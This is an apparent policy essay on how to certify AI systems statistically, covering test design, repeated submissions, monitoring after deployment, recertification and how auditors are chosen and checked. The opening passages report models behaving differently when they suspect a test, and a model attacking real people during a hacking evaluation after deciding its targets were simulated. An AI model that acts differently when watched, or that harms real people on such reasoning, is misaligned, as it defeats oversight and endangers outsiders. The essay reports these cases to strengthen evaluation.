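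Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test by running the same cases with and without cues that reveal one. If the failure rate changes, they know the certificate is unreliable, although they still don't know the rate in real use. It is better to make the test hard to distinguish from real use. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, their models suspected a test about as often as they did in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional tests. This is harder with agents, because testers must also imitate their tools and files.

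*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives developers good reason to count a failure even if the model thought that nothing was real. In July 2026, during a hacking test run by the British government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the investigators recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation.

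### Repeated submissions

Levy and Perl expect developers to respond to a failed test by retraining the system on its weak points and submitting it again, as often as they update their software. Suppose a developer submits 20 unsafe versions, each just over the bound and each with a 5% chance of passing on a fresh sample. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The calculation for the version that passes is correct, and its certificate looks the same as one for a version that passed on the first attempt.

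If each version is tested on fresh samples, repeated submission mostly lets through systems that are slightly too dangerous, because the 5% chance of passing applies only to versions barely over the bound. A version that fails at twice the permitted rate has a 0.25% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, so 20 such versions have about a 5% chance of producing at least one certificate.

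Reusing the sample after training on it is much worse. Suppose the X-ray program misses 5 collapsed lungs per 1,000 scans, and the testers find 15 misses in 3,000 scans. The developer trains the program on those 15 scans, and the testers run the same 3,000 again. The program will probably pass, although it may still miss almost 5 per 1,000 among new patients. With a miss rate of 5 per 1,000, its chance of having no misses on a fresh sample of 3,000 scans would be about three in ten million.

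Certification bodies need a shared record of every submission, including failures, to detect repeated attempts. Otherwise a developer could resubmit a rejected version to another body or under a new name. Developers can still run as many tests as they like on their own data, since choosing the best version that way does no harm if the official sample is new and secret.

Schweighofer and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted error α among the versions in advance. This can work even if nobody knows how many versions there will be. The first version gets half of α, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so the total never exceeds α. For a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the first version needs about 3,700 failure-free trials. Each later version needs about 700 more than the one before, and the twentieth needs about 17,000. This gives the developer a reason to fix the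 program properly before testing another version.

### Harm outside the definition

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Testers certifying that model against a list of known kinds of failure would not have counted it, however many conversations they read. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated search of simulated conversations for unfamiliar misbehaviour would have revealed it before release. Testers should run such a search before they settle the definition of failure, and then count failures in a fresh sample.

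A definition of failure can also cover the right subject and still leave out the harm. The X-ray program fails when it marks a collapsed lung "not urgent", but the harm to the patient comes from delay. If the program marks 60 scans as urgent overnight and a radiologist starts reading them in the morning at five minutes each, a patient whose scan shows a collapsed lung may wait another five hours. This wait does not count as a failure, because the program marked the scan urgent.

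Safety tests for chatbots can have the same weakness. In the benchmark that Stanovsky and colleagues used, a model gets full marks for refusing a harmful request, so if someone asks about methods of suicide, a curt refusal scores as well as one that directs the person to help. Because PROSAC counts only images that the classifier got right before the attack, a classifier that mislabels every image has an adversarial risk of zero. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks from leading conferences and concluded that most don't measure what matters.

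An easy check is to collect recorded injuries from similar products and count how many meet the definition of failure. If half of the patients harmed last year had been waiting in a queue, the hospital needs a second bound, on the time until a radiologist opens an urgent scan. That time depends on staffing as well as software, so the certificate would have to cover the hospital's whole procedure, much as the FAA certifies complete aircraft.

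### Are stated premises easier to challenge?

Levy and Perl reply that their guarantee is openly conditional and that anyone can refute it by repeating the test, whereas process documents contain no claim about the system's behaviour that a test could refute. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further in *Declare and Justify*, proposing that regulators require developers to identify and justify the main assumptions behind their evaluations. A critic who knows that a certificate assumes standing patients or a particular attack can look for patients in bed or try another attack. A statement that the company has appointed a safety officer gives the critic much less to refute, and it may be true even if the product is dangerous.

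This is a good argument for stating the premises, but repeating the test doesn't check them. If a chatbot recognises the first test, it will probably recognise the second, and both will give the same wrong figure. A critic has to change the test, which requires access to the system and perhaps to records of real use. Very strict bounds are hard to refute even with full access. A braking system that fails ten times as often as a bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows still averages 100 million hours between failures.

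The contrast with process documents is also overstated, because they make up much of the evidence for the premises. Only the developer's records can show whether the test scans were used in training or how many versions came before this one. An assessor has to judge that evidence, and doubts about the separate premises add up. Someone who is 95% sure of each of five premises may be only 75% sure that all five are true, and raising the statistical confidence from 95% to 99% doesn't reduce that doubt.

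A certificate should therefore list the evidence for each premise and give outsiders enough access to challenge it. Otherwise, the certificate may be harder to challenge than a process document, because a hospital manager who would question a vague assurance of safety may not know how to dispute a figure of 0.92 per 1,000.

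## Keeping a certificate valid after deployment

The specimen X-ray certificate expires on 30 November 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the program or the machines. This rule works for a program that changes once a year, but a chatbot updated weekly would lose its certificate with every update. The rule also doesn't cover changes that nobody decides to make, such as the arrival of a new kind of patient.

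### What can end a certificate's validity

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients than the developer's data contained. The developer retrains the program overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the developer does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the developer insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

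The outbreak could have invalidated a certificate even if nobody had changed the code. If the program misjudges 1 in 1,000 younger patients and 5 in 1,000 older ones, and the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%, its failure rate rises from 1.8 to 3.4 per 1,000. Nurses who find that the program is usually right may also stop checking the patients it rates as low priority, so each mistake does more harm. And if a developer gives a chatbot access to email, the chatbot can fail in ways that the testers had no reason to count.

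An update to another vendor's program can also invalidate a certificate. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one vendor's program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another vendor's program uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates the risk program, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now indicates a slightly different risk, so the alarm program may miss patients who are getting worse, even though its own code hasn't changed. A certificate for the alarm program should therefore list the programs that supply its inputs, with their versions.

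AI systems still need monitoring after release, even if the test before release is made stricter. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves this for the worst case, in which a system behaves well until it is certified and nobody can revoke the certificate. Changing the test does not reduce the number of failures such a system could later cause, as long as testers still certify good systems equally often.

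### Which changes should trigger recertification

The EU's AI Act treats a high-risk system as new after a "substantial modification" and requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the developer did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Schnurr applies the definition to software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the employer starts using the software to choose staff for promotion, its purpose has clearly changed. Routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications is a less clear case. So is a manager lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, which changes who gets an interview but leaves the code and training data the same. The vendor may also replace the underlying language model with a newer one.

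"Material change" is hard to define because the size of a software change doesn't reliably predict how much the system's behaviour will change. Adding a few words to a chatbot's instructions can unlock an ability, while completely retraining the model may not change its failure rate. Schnurr suggests sorting changes by where they occur (the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the human oversight) and adding numerical thresholds where feasible.

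A probabilistic certificate has a numerical threshold, δ, so an update is material if the evidence no longer shows that the system meets δ. Ferrario's criterion is stricter, because it counts a system as the same only if its function, requirements and level of trustworthiness are all unchanged. Taken literally, that would make an improved program a new system, which is unnecessary for a certificate that only sets an upper limit on failures.

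A new purpose, a new group of users, a new tool or the removal of a safeguard should always trigger recertification, because the old definition of failure or the old operating domain no longer fits. For routine updates, the developer can decide whether to recertify after a quick comparison with the certified version. Each update should be compared with that version rather than the previous update, or many small changes could add up unnoticed.

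### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Version 4.3 of the X-ray program can miss a collapsed lung only if version 4.2 would have missed it too, or if 4.3 marks "not urgent" a scan that 4.2 would have marked "urgent". Therefore

P(4.3 fails) ≤ P(4.2 fails) + P(4.3 downgrades a scan that 4.2 marks urgent).

The specimen test puts an upper limit of 0.92 per 1,000 on the first term. To find a limit for the second, the developer runs both versions on recent scans and counts the downgrades, which takes computing time but no radiologists. If 60,000 scans produce none, the second term is at most 0.05 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. The two limits add up to 0.97 per 1,000, which is still within the bound, but the combined confidence is only 90% because either limit could be wrong. If there are downgrades, radiologists can read just those scans and count the ones that show a collapse.

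This method suits programs with few possible answers. Two versions of a chatbot rarely give the same answer word for word, so someone would have to judge nearly every pair. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work on other ways to reuse evidence after a change. One relies on the assumption that the change was an improvement. Another uses the assessor's prior confidence that the software has no faults, which helps most when there is little data from after the change. Neither assumption is safe for a language model, since retraining can improve it on average and still introduce a rare new fault, as happened with calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

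A cruder approach is to give old trials less weight. At half weight, the specimen test becomes two failures in 5,000 scans. Certifying a bound of 1 per 1,000 with two failures takes about 6,300 scans in total, so 1,300 new scans without a failure would be enough. But the weight is a guess, so the result no longer has a genuine confidence level.

EU guidance on product rules lets manufacturers skip retesting anything that a modification does not affect. This is sensible for a machine with separate parts, but retraining a neural network to fix one weakness changes weights that the rest of its behaviour also depends on. The developer would have to show that the other test results still hold before skipping those tests.

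### Monitoring with a running test

To monitor the X-ray program, the hospital randomly samples the scans it reads, whatever the program's verdict, and has three radiologists label them without knowing that verdict. The hospital records the program version, the machine, the patient group and the type of any mistake. Each labelled scan then updates a statistical test. The hospital decides beforehand how to respond to an alarm, for instance by immediately having a radiologist read every scan until someone finds the cause.

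Ordinary tests are unsuitable for repeated checks because every repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. If a hospital runs a separate test each month with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A sequential test keeps the total chance below 5%, even if the hospital looks at the result after every scan.

Suppose the hospital wants to know if the failure rate has risen from 1 to 2 per 1,000. It starts with a score of 1. After each failure, it multiplies the score by 0.002/0.001, which is 2. After each correct result, it multiplies the score by 0.998/0.999, which is slightly less than 1. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 20.

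If the true rate is still 1 per 1,000, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998/0.999) = 1.

The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who plays a fair game and cannot borrow. However long the game lasts, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 times the original stake. This result is called Ville's inequality, and a score with this property is called an e-process. Singh uses the same test in the opposite direction to issue certificates, and points out that the trials need not be independent. In the hospital's version, the guarantee holds as long as the chance of failure on the next scan, given everything seen so far, never exceeds 1 in 1,000.

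If the true rate is 2 per 1,000, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of

0.002 × ln 2 + 0.998 × ln(0.998/0.999) = 0.000387

per scan. It has to reach ln 20, which is about 3.0, so the alarm takes about 3.0/0.000387, or 7,700 labelled scans on average. The real average is nearer 8,400, because the last failure usually carries the score past 20.

A hospital that reads 50,000 scans a year and labels all of them would take about two months to detect the change. In that time, the program would miss about 17 collapsed lungs instead of 8. If the hospital labels only one scan in ten, detection takes 20 months. The size of the rise affects detection time even more. With a test designed for it, detecting a jump to 10 per 1,000 would take a few hundred labelled scans, but detecting a rise to 1.1 per 1,000 would take about 620,000.

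The score also falls while the program performs well. After 50,000 scans at exactly 1 failure per 1,000, it will typically be about one five-millionth. If the failure rate then doubles, the alarm will take about another 48,000 scans. The hospital can avoid this delay by starting a new test each month and dividing the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm equally among the year's twelve tests. Each score then has to reach 240 instead of 20, and detection takes about 14,800 scans from the next restart.

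A test designed to detect a doubling may never detect a smaller rise. With these settings, the score tends to fall whenever the true rate is below about 1.44 per 1,000. Averaging several scores, each designed for a different rise, solves this problem. Singh proves that if an alarm permanently revokes the certificate, a monitor of this kind limits failures beyond the certified rate to roughly the square root of the number of trials. In an experiment with AI agents under deliberate attack, the monitor cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities. Some of that reduction may be because agents whose permission had been revoked carried out fewer tasks.

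If a regulator wants to see the failure rate itself, the monitor can produce a confidence sequence, which is a range of possible rates recalculated after every case. If the rate is constant, there is a 95% chance that every range in the sequence contains it. To find the range, the monitor runs a test like the one above for each possible rate and rules out those whose score reaches 20. If the rate changes, the range may be slow to reflect the change because it mixes old data with new.

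### Adjusting the system instead

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses recent labelled cases to adjust a system's settings. The X-ray program marks a scan urgent when its suspicion score is above a threshold, so a lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. The hospital takes n recent scans and chooses the highest threshold at which the number of misses, k, satisfies

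(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ δ.

With 10,000 scans and a bound of 1 per 1,000, conformal risk control can accept up to nine misses. The specimen test accepted only four, because it had to show with 95% confidence that one particular program met the bound. Conformal risk control guarantees only that the chance of a miss on the next scan, averaged over all the samples the hospital might have drawn, is at most δ.

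The guarantee requires the old scans and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. A new machine or an outbreak breaks this assumption, and nothing in the calculation reveals it, so the hospital would still need the running test.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

If the program misses a collapsed lung, the hospital may not find out until the patient returns two weeks later. Counting the scan as correct in the meantime makes the failure rate look too low, especially for the newest version. It is better to wait a fixed period, such as 30 days, before counting any scan, even though this delays every alarm by the same period.

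Other outcomes never appear because the system prevented them. As Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after a car's monitor has braked may not show that braking was necessary. Engineers can use the recorded data to simulate what would have happened without braking, but the result depends on how the simulation models other drivers' responses. An employer likewise never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done. It could interview a small random share of the people its software rejects, but a carmaker cannot switch off the brakes at random.

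Developers who lack data on outcomes can still monitor the inputs. Schweighofer and colleagues report that TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors found some developers had no controls for drift. Levy and Perl propose an onboard monitor that brings a car to a safe state when conditions leave the certified domain, for example in extreme weather. Monitoring inputs protects only against changes that someone thought to measure. Inputs can also change harmlessly, so in 2022 Podkopaev and Ramdas designed sequential tests that ignore such changes and raise an alarm only when errors increase significantly. Their tests need labelled outcomes, though, and there is no general way to avoid this, because errors can increase while the inputs look the same. For example, a new virus can make a mild cough dangerous without changing how patients' records look.

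Very rare failures are hard to monitor even with perfect labelling, because too few of them occur. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 in a million takes about 7.7 million labelled cases. Engineers can instead count warning signs, such as near misses or hard braking, as long as these remain linked to the harm. For example, an update that makes a car brake more gently could halve the number of hard stops without preventing any deaths.

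### Monitoring rules in practice

Of the four regimes compared here, only the EU's approval rules for automated vehicles suggest a general numerical limit on harm, and that limit is not binding.

| Regime | Checks after release | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| US change plans for AI medical devices | The maker tests each planned update as agreed | Pass marks for each product, no general limit |
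| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider collects and reviews experience from use | None |
| Automated vehicles | Companies report crashes and other safety problems | In the EU, an indicative 1 death per 10 million hours, for approval |
| AIUC-1 for AI agents | Technical tests at least every three months | None on the failure rate |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to an AI medical device before the maker has made them. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the planned modifications, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the maker of the X-ray program wanted to support a third machine model, its plan would cover which scans it will collect, how it will retrain the program, what the new version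 must achieve and how hospitals will learn of the update. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker needs no new application to release a version that passes the agreed tests. It could not use the plan to release a version that fails them, or to add tumour detection.

These plans are the closest existing counterpart to recertifying a system against a fixed δ. The maker proposes the pass marks, but the FDA reviews them before anyone knows the results. A plan should also require new test scans for each version.

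The AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment. The FDA reviews every change plan, but many providers of high-risk systems in the EU may do the assessment themselves. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider who defines it very broadly could avoid most later reassessments, so a plan should set performance limits as well as list the kinds of change.

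Article 72 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to have a plan for monitoring their systems in use, so that they notice when something needs correcting. The article sets no sample size, alarm rule or maximum failure rate. The original text of *Chapter IX* required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. *Regulation 2026/1744* replaced that requirement with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027.

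In 2021, the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The EU's 2022 approval rules require manufacturers to report safety problems in service, and suggest one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for approval. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 15 hours a day operates for about 16 million hours a year, so monitoring it would take about five years to detect a doubling of that rate.

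Crash reports can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that cameras on its buses had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to prevent this. Waymo then issued a software recall.

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a certificate shows that an organisation has implemented and tested risk controls. It lasts 12 months, but Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says it stays valid only with technical testing at least every three months. The Cloud Security Alliance lists false statements, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs among the risks tested.

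If a developer updates an agent weekly, the agent will change about 13 times between quarterly tests. With 1,000 cases per test, an agent whose failure rate had doubled from 1 to 2 per 1,000 would still fail no more than once in 41% of tests, while an unchanged agent would fail at least twice in 26% of them. The test would almost certainly detect a rise to 10 failures per 1,000, but by then the agent might have been failing at that rate for three months. Random checks of the agent's real work between tests would detect a failure rate that high much sooner.

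## Who issues certificates and who checks the issuers

Someone has to sample the X-ray scans, get radiologists to read them, count the program's misses and sign the certificate. The developer could do this most cheaply, but it wants the program to pass. An outside certifier has less stake in the result but usually depends on the developer for its information and its fee.

### Four possible issuers

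| Issuer | Expertise | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the system best | Complete | None | Lowest |
| Private certification body | Varies, and buyers can't easily judge it | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | The developer pays a fee |
| State-designated verifier | The state checks it | The contract, plus any legal rights | Rules limit conflicts of interest, but the developer usually still pays | A fee, plus the cost of state supervision |
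| Public agency | Struggles to match AI companies' salaries | Can have legal power to demand records | No fee to lose, but open to political pressure | Taxpayers or a levy on industry |

Self-certification works best where other people can easily catch a false claim. Repeating the specimen X-ray test would take 500 hours of radiologists' time, with three radiologists each spending a minute on each of 10,000 scans. At £100 an hour, that costs £50,000, which is a lot for one hospital but only £500 each for a hundred hospitals that share the result. A developer who lied about its miss rate would therefore risk being caught, but nobody could cheaply expose a lie about a failure rate of one in a billion.

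Some AI companies now want outsiders to test their models. *SB 813* (2026), by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He argues that regulators should treat the most capable models like aeroplanes and block the release of any that fail safety tests. A qualified third party would run the tests, which would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Two years earlier, Anthropic thought it wasn't yet clear what standards such tests should apply.

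### The chain of checking

A certification body checks the developer, an accreditation body checks the certification body, and the state checks the accreditation body. In the EU, an authority in each member state designates and supervises notified bodies, often relying on the national accreditation body to assess their competence. National accreditation bodies also review one another.

Each of these bodies mostly examines the procedures of the one below it. An accreditor reads a certification body's manuals, checks its staff's qualifications and watches some of its audits, but it rarely repeats a test. A false result can therefore get through the whole chain if the paperwork is good.

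Numerical certificates would make a better check possible. Medical laboratories already take tests in which they analyse samples whose contents only the organiser knows. An accreditor could test a certification body in the same way, by sending it an X-ray program that the accreditor has altered to miss 3 collapsed lungs per 1,000 scans. In a test of 10,000 scans, the altered program would miss about 30. The specimen certificate allows at most four misses, and the program's chance of staying within that limit is less than one in 100 million. If the certification body passed it, the accreditor would have good reason to question the body's testing.

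### European Union

None of the laws and agreements described here requires a numerical bound on a system's failure probability. They differ mainly in whether they require an outsider to look at the system.

The EU's AI Act lets providers assess most high-risk AI systems themselves. It lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them, including hiring, education and policing, the provider assesses its own system. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes face recognition, the provider may do this only if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, an outside assessor called a notified body must be involved. High-risk AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices, gets one under the law for that product. The X-ray program would therefore need a notified body, but a program that rejects job applicants would not.

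These rules do not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for the eight listed areas to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, then by August 2025, but they missed both deadlines. They published one, on quality management systems, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

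A testing standard could help probabilistic certification more than a management-system standard, because it could prescribe how to draw the sample and calculate the upper limit, even if someone else had to choose δ. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

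### California and Illinois

Two California laws from September 2026 set up a supervised market for AI audits. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the rules for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must demonstrate its competence and propose its own metrics and methods. An IVO may charge market rates to the companies it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney describes the scheme as voluntary, though an audit can count as evidence in court.

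The June 2026 draft of the law, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, came closer to a safety bound. It would have created a commission to write safety standards and required IVOs to be able to verify that a system had reached an appropriate level of risk and would stay there. The commission could have expressed that level as a number. The final law has no such commission and requires only that an IVO be able to assess risks and identify suitable methods.

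AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" audit. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors from assessing their own work or negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft also barred them from taking such a job for a year after the audit, but the final law doesn't. Audit reports must list anything within their scope that the auditor could not examine. Auditors must also explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, which would help anyone who doubted a test like RoMA.

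Registration is a much weaker check than accreditation because the state does not test the auditor's competence first. The auditor just supplies information and pays a fee. Even so, the agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The law may also not cover statistical testing. It covers audits that examine the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, and a firm that only counts an X-ray program's misses arguably isn't examining any of these.

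Illinois law SB 315 will require some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028, and publish a redacted copy of the report. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue.

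The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act. The developer's main duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer chooses the framework's thresholds, so one that sets lax thresholds and keeps to them can pass.

### Voluntary schemes

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and report to an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. He also spoke of a possible ten-person board to police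 AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, or leave the worst risks out of the audit, and still keep its promise. The criticism is fair, although Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules.

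The British government concluded in 2025 that the country's AI assurance market was too immature for accreditation to achieve much. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies offering AI assurance but finds the quality of their services unclear. It cites a study suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The department decided to start with the individual assessors. A consortium is drawing up a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills they need, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. Separately, UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems.

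The roadmap does not cover the certification of AI products, but it gives a reason to expect trouble with it. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for computer security, took six months to a year on average. At that speed, a chatbot updated weekly would go through at least 25 versions before its certificate arrived.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from pollution control. Certain factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with 473 factories.

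The researchers changed nothing for 240 of them. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

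The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Measuring dust again is far easier than reassessing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. But the experiment is a close analogy for systems whose failures people can count, such as the X-ray program.

The experiment makes the American rules on payment look inadequate. California forbids IVOs to accept a fee that depends on the result, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state's Senate passed. Even without such a fee, an auditor has a reason to please the client, who can hire someone else next year. Both measures leave the choice of auditor to the developer. Under the EU's AI Act, too, a provider that needs a notified body can generally choose which one to use.

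### Two certification failures

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to about 300,000 women. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German firm separate from TÜV AUSTRIA. In a 2017 judgment on a patient's claim, the EU's Court of Justice recorded that TÜV Rheinland had visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and had never inspected the implants or the company's business records. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

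TÜV Rheinland was responsible for assessing PIP's quality system, and PIP's documents described a good one. EU law now requires notified bodies to make surprise visits to medical device makers at least once every five years and to test product samples. The equivalent for AI is to test, without warning, the version customers are using instead of a copy the developer has prepared for the test.

The FAA, a public agency, certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the agency's behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aeroplane's 87 certification plans to them, according to the US transport department's inspector general. A 2020 House of Representatives committee report on the aeroplane cites an internal survey in which 39% of the employees with this role reported undue pressure.

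Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the flight-control software in normal flight as "major", for which the FAA's limit is about 1 in 100,000 per hour instead of 1 in a billion. The rating relied on pilots responding within four seconds. The committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. It also found that Boeing had not told the FAA. An AI developer that helps define "failure" could likewise obtain a lenient bound before any test begins.

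The FAA also failed to act on its own risk estimate. After the first crash, in October 2018, it calculated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aeroplane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed in March 2019. A certification scheme therefore needs more than a public regulator and a good estimate. It also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for what happens when the estimate is too high.

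### Taking the choice away from the developer

Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. This works best with many interchangeable auditors, as in Gujarat. If only three firms can competently test a frontier model, its developer can build relationships with all three, and each firm will see competing developers' secrets. It should be easier to find enough qualified firms for X-ray programs.

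Under pooled payment, developers pay into a common fund, which pays each auditor a set fee. This removes the auditor's reason to please a particular client, but it gives the auditor a reason to be careless, because a careless test earns the same fee as a thorough one. Pooled payment therefore also needs repeat checks.

Repeat checks can be fairly small and still expose gross dishonesty, though they will miss most borderline cases. Suppose an agency repeats one certification test in five, using 1,000 fresh scans, and investigates if the program misses four or more collapsed lungs. A program that exactly meets the bound of 1 miss per 1,000 will trigger an investigation about 2% of the time. One that misses 5 per 1,000 will trigger it 74% of the time, but one that misses 1.5 per 1,000 will trigger it only 7% of the time.

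An auditor who knowingly passes a program that misses 5 per 1,000 has about a 15% chance of triggering an investigation, since the agency repeats only a fifth of the tests. If the auditor does this ten times, the chance rises to 80%. A single false certificate becomes unprofitable when the penalty is about seven times what the auditor gains from it. Losing accreditation would probably cost a firm that much, but a small fine might not.

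A public clearinghouse could run all of this. Developers would apply to it instead of to an auditor. It would assign the auditor, pay them from the fund, keep the test scans secret and hold the shared record of submissions that exposes repeated attempts. It could also check whether many upper limits are just under δ and almost none just over, the kind of pattern that exposed the auditors in Gujarat. That would mean someone is probably adjusting results.

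The main danger of a clearinghouse is that so much would depend on one organisation. If someone leaked its test scans, every later certificate based on them would be worthless, and a developer would need to influence only that organisation. Auditors and their clients may also resist the change. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit-rating agencies to securities, because issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. The final law replaced the board with a study, and the regulator never set up a board. A clearinghouse for one type of product, such as programs that read medical images, would be easier to start and would show whether the idea works.

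### What a verifier needs to repeat a test

To repeat the specimen test, a verifier needs version 4.2 with its factory settings, the procedure for sampling scans, scans from patients the developer has never seen, and the radiologists' rule for what counts as a miss. It doesn't need the program's code. For a chatbot, it also needs the exact model, its hidden instructions, its temperature setting and its tools, and permission to send tens of thousands of queries. RoMA requires the model's confidence scores, and the importance sampling that Angell and colleagues used requires its weights.

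A second test will rarely give the same count as the first. If it finds 7 misses in 10,000 scans instead of 4, the upper limit is 1.31 per 1,000, and the program would fail if this were its only test. Chance easily explains the difference, though. The two tests together give 11 misses in 20,000 scans, with an upper limit of 0.91 per 1,000. The rules should therefore state beforehand whether a repeat replaces the original test or adds to it. If the second test finds 12 misses, chance is a poor explanation, because when two equally large tests of the same program produce 16 misses in total, the first will have four or fewer less than 4% of the time. The verifier should then check whether the program, the patients or the radiologists' standards have changed.

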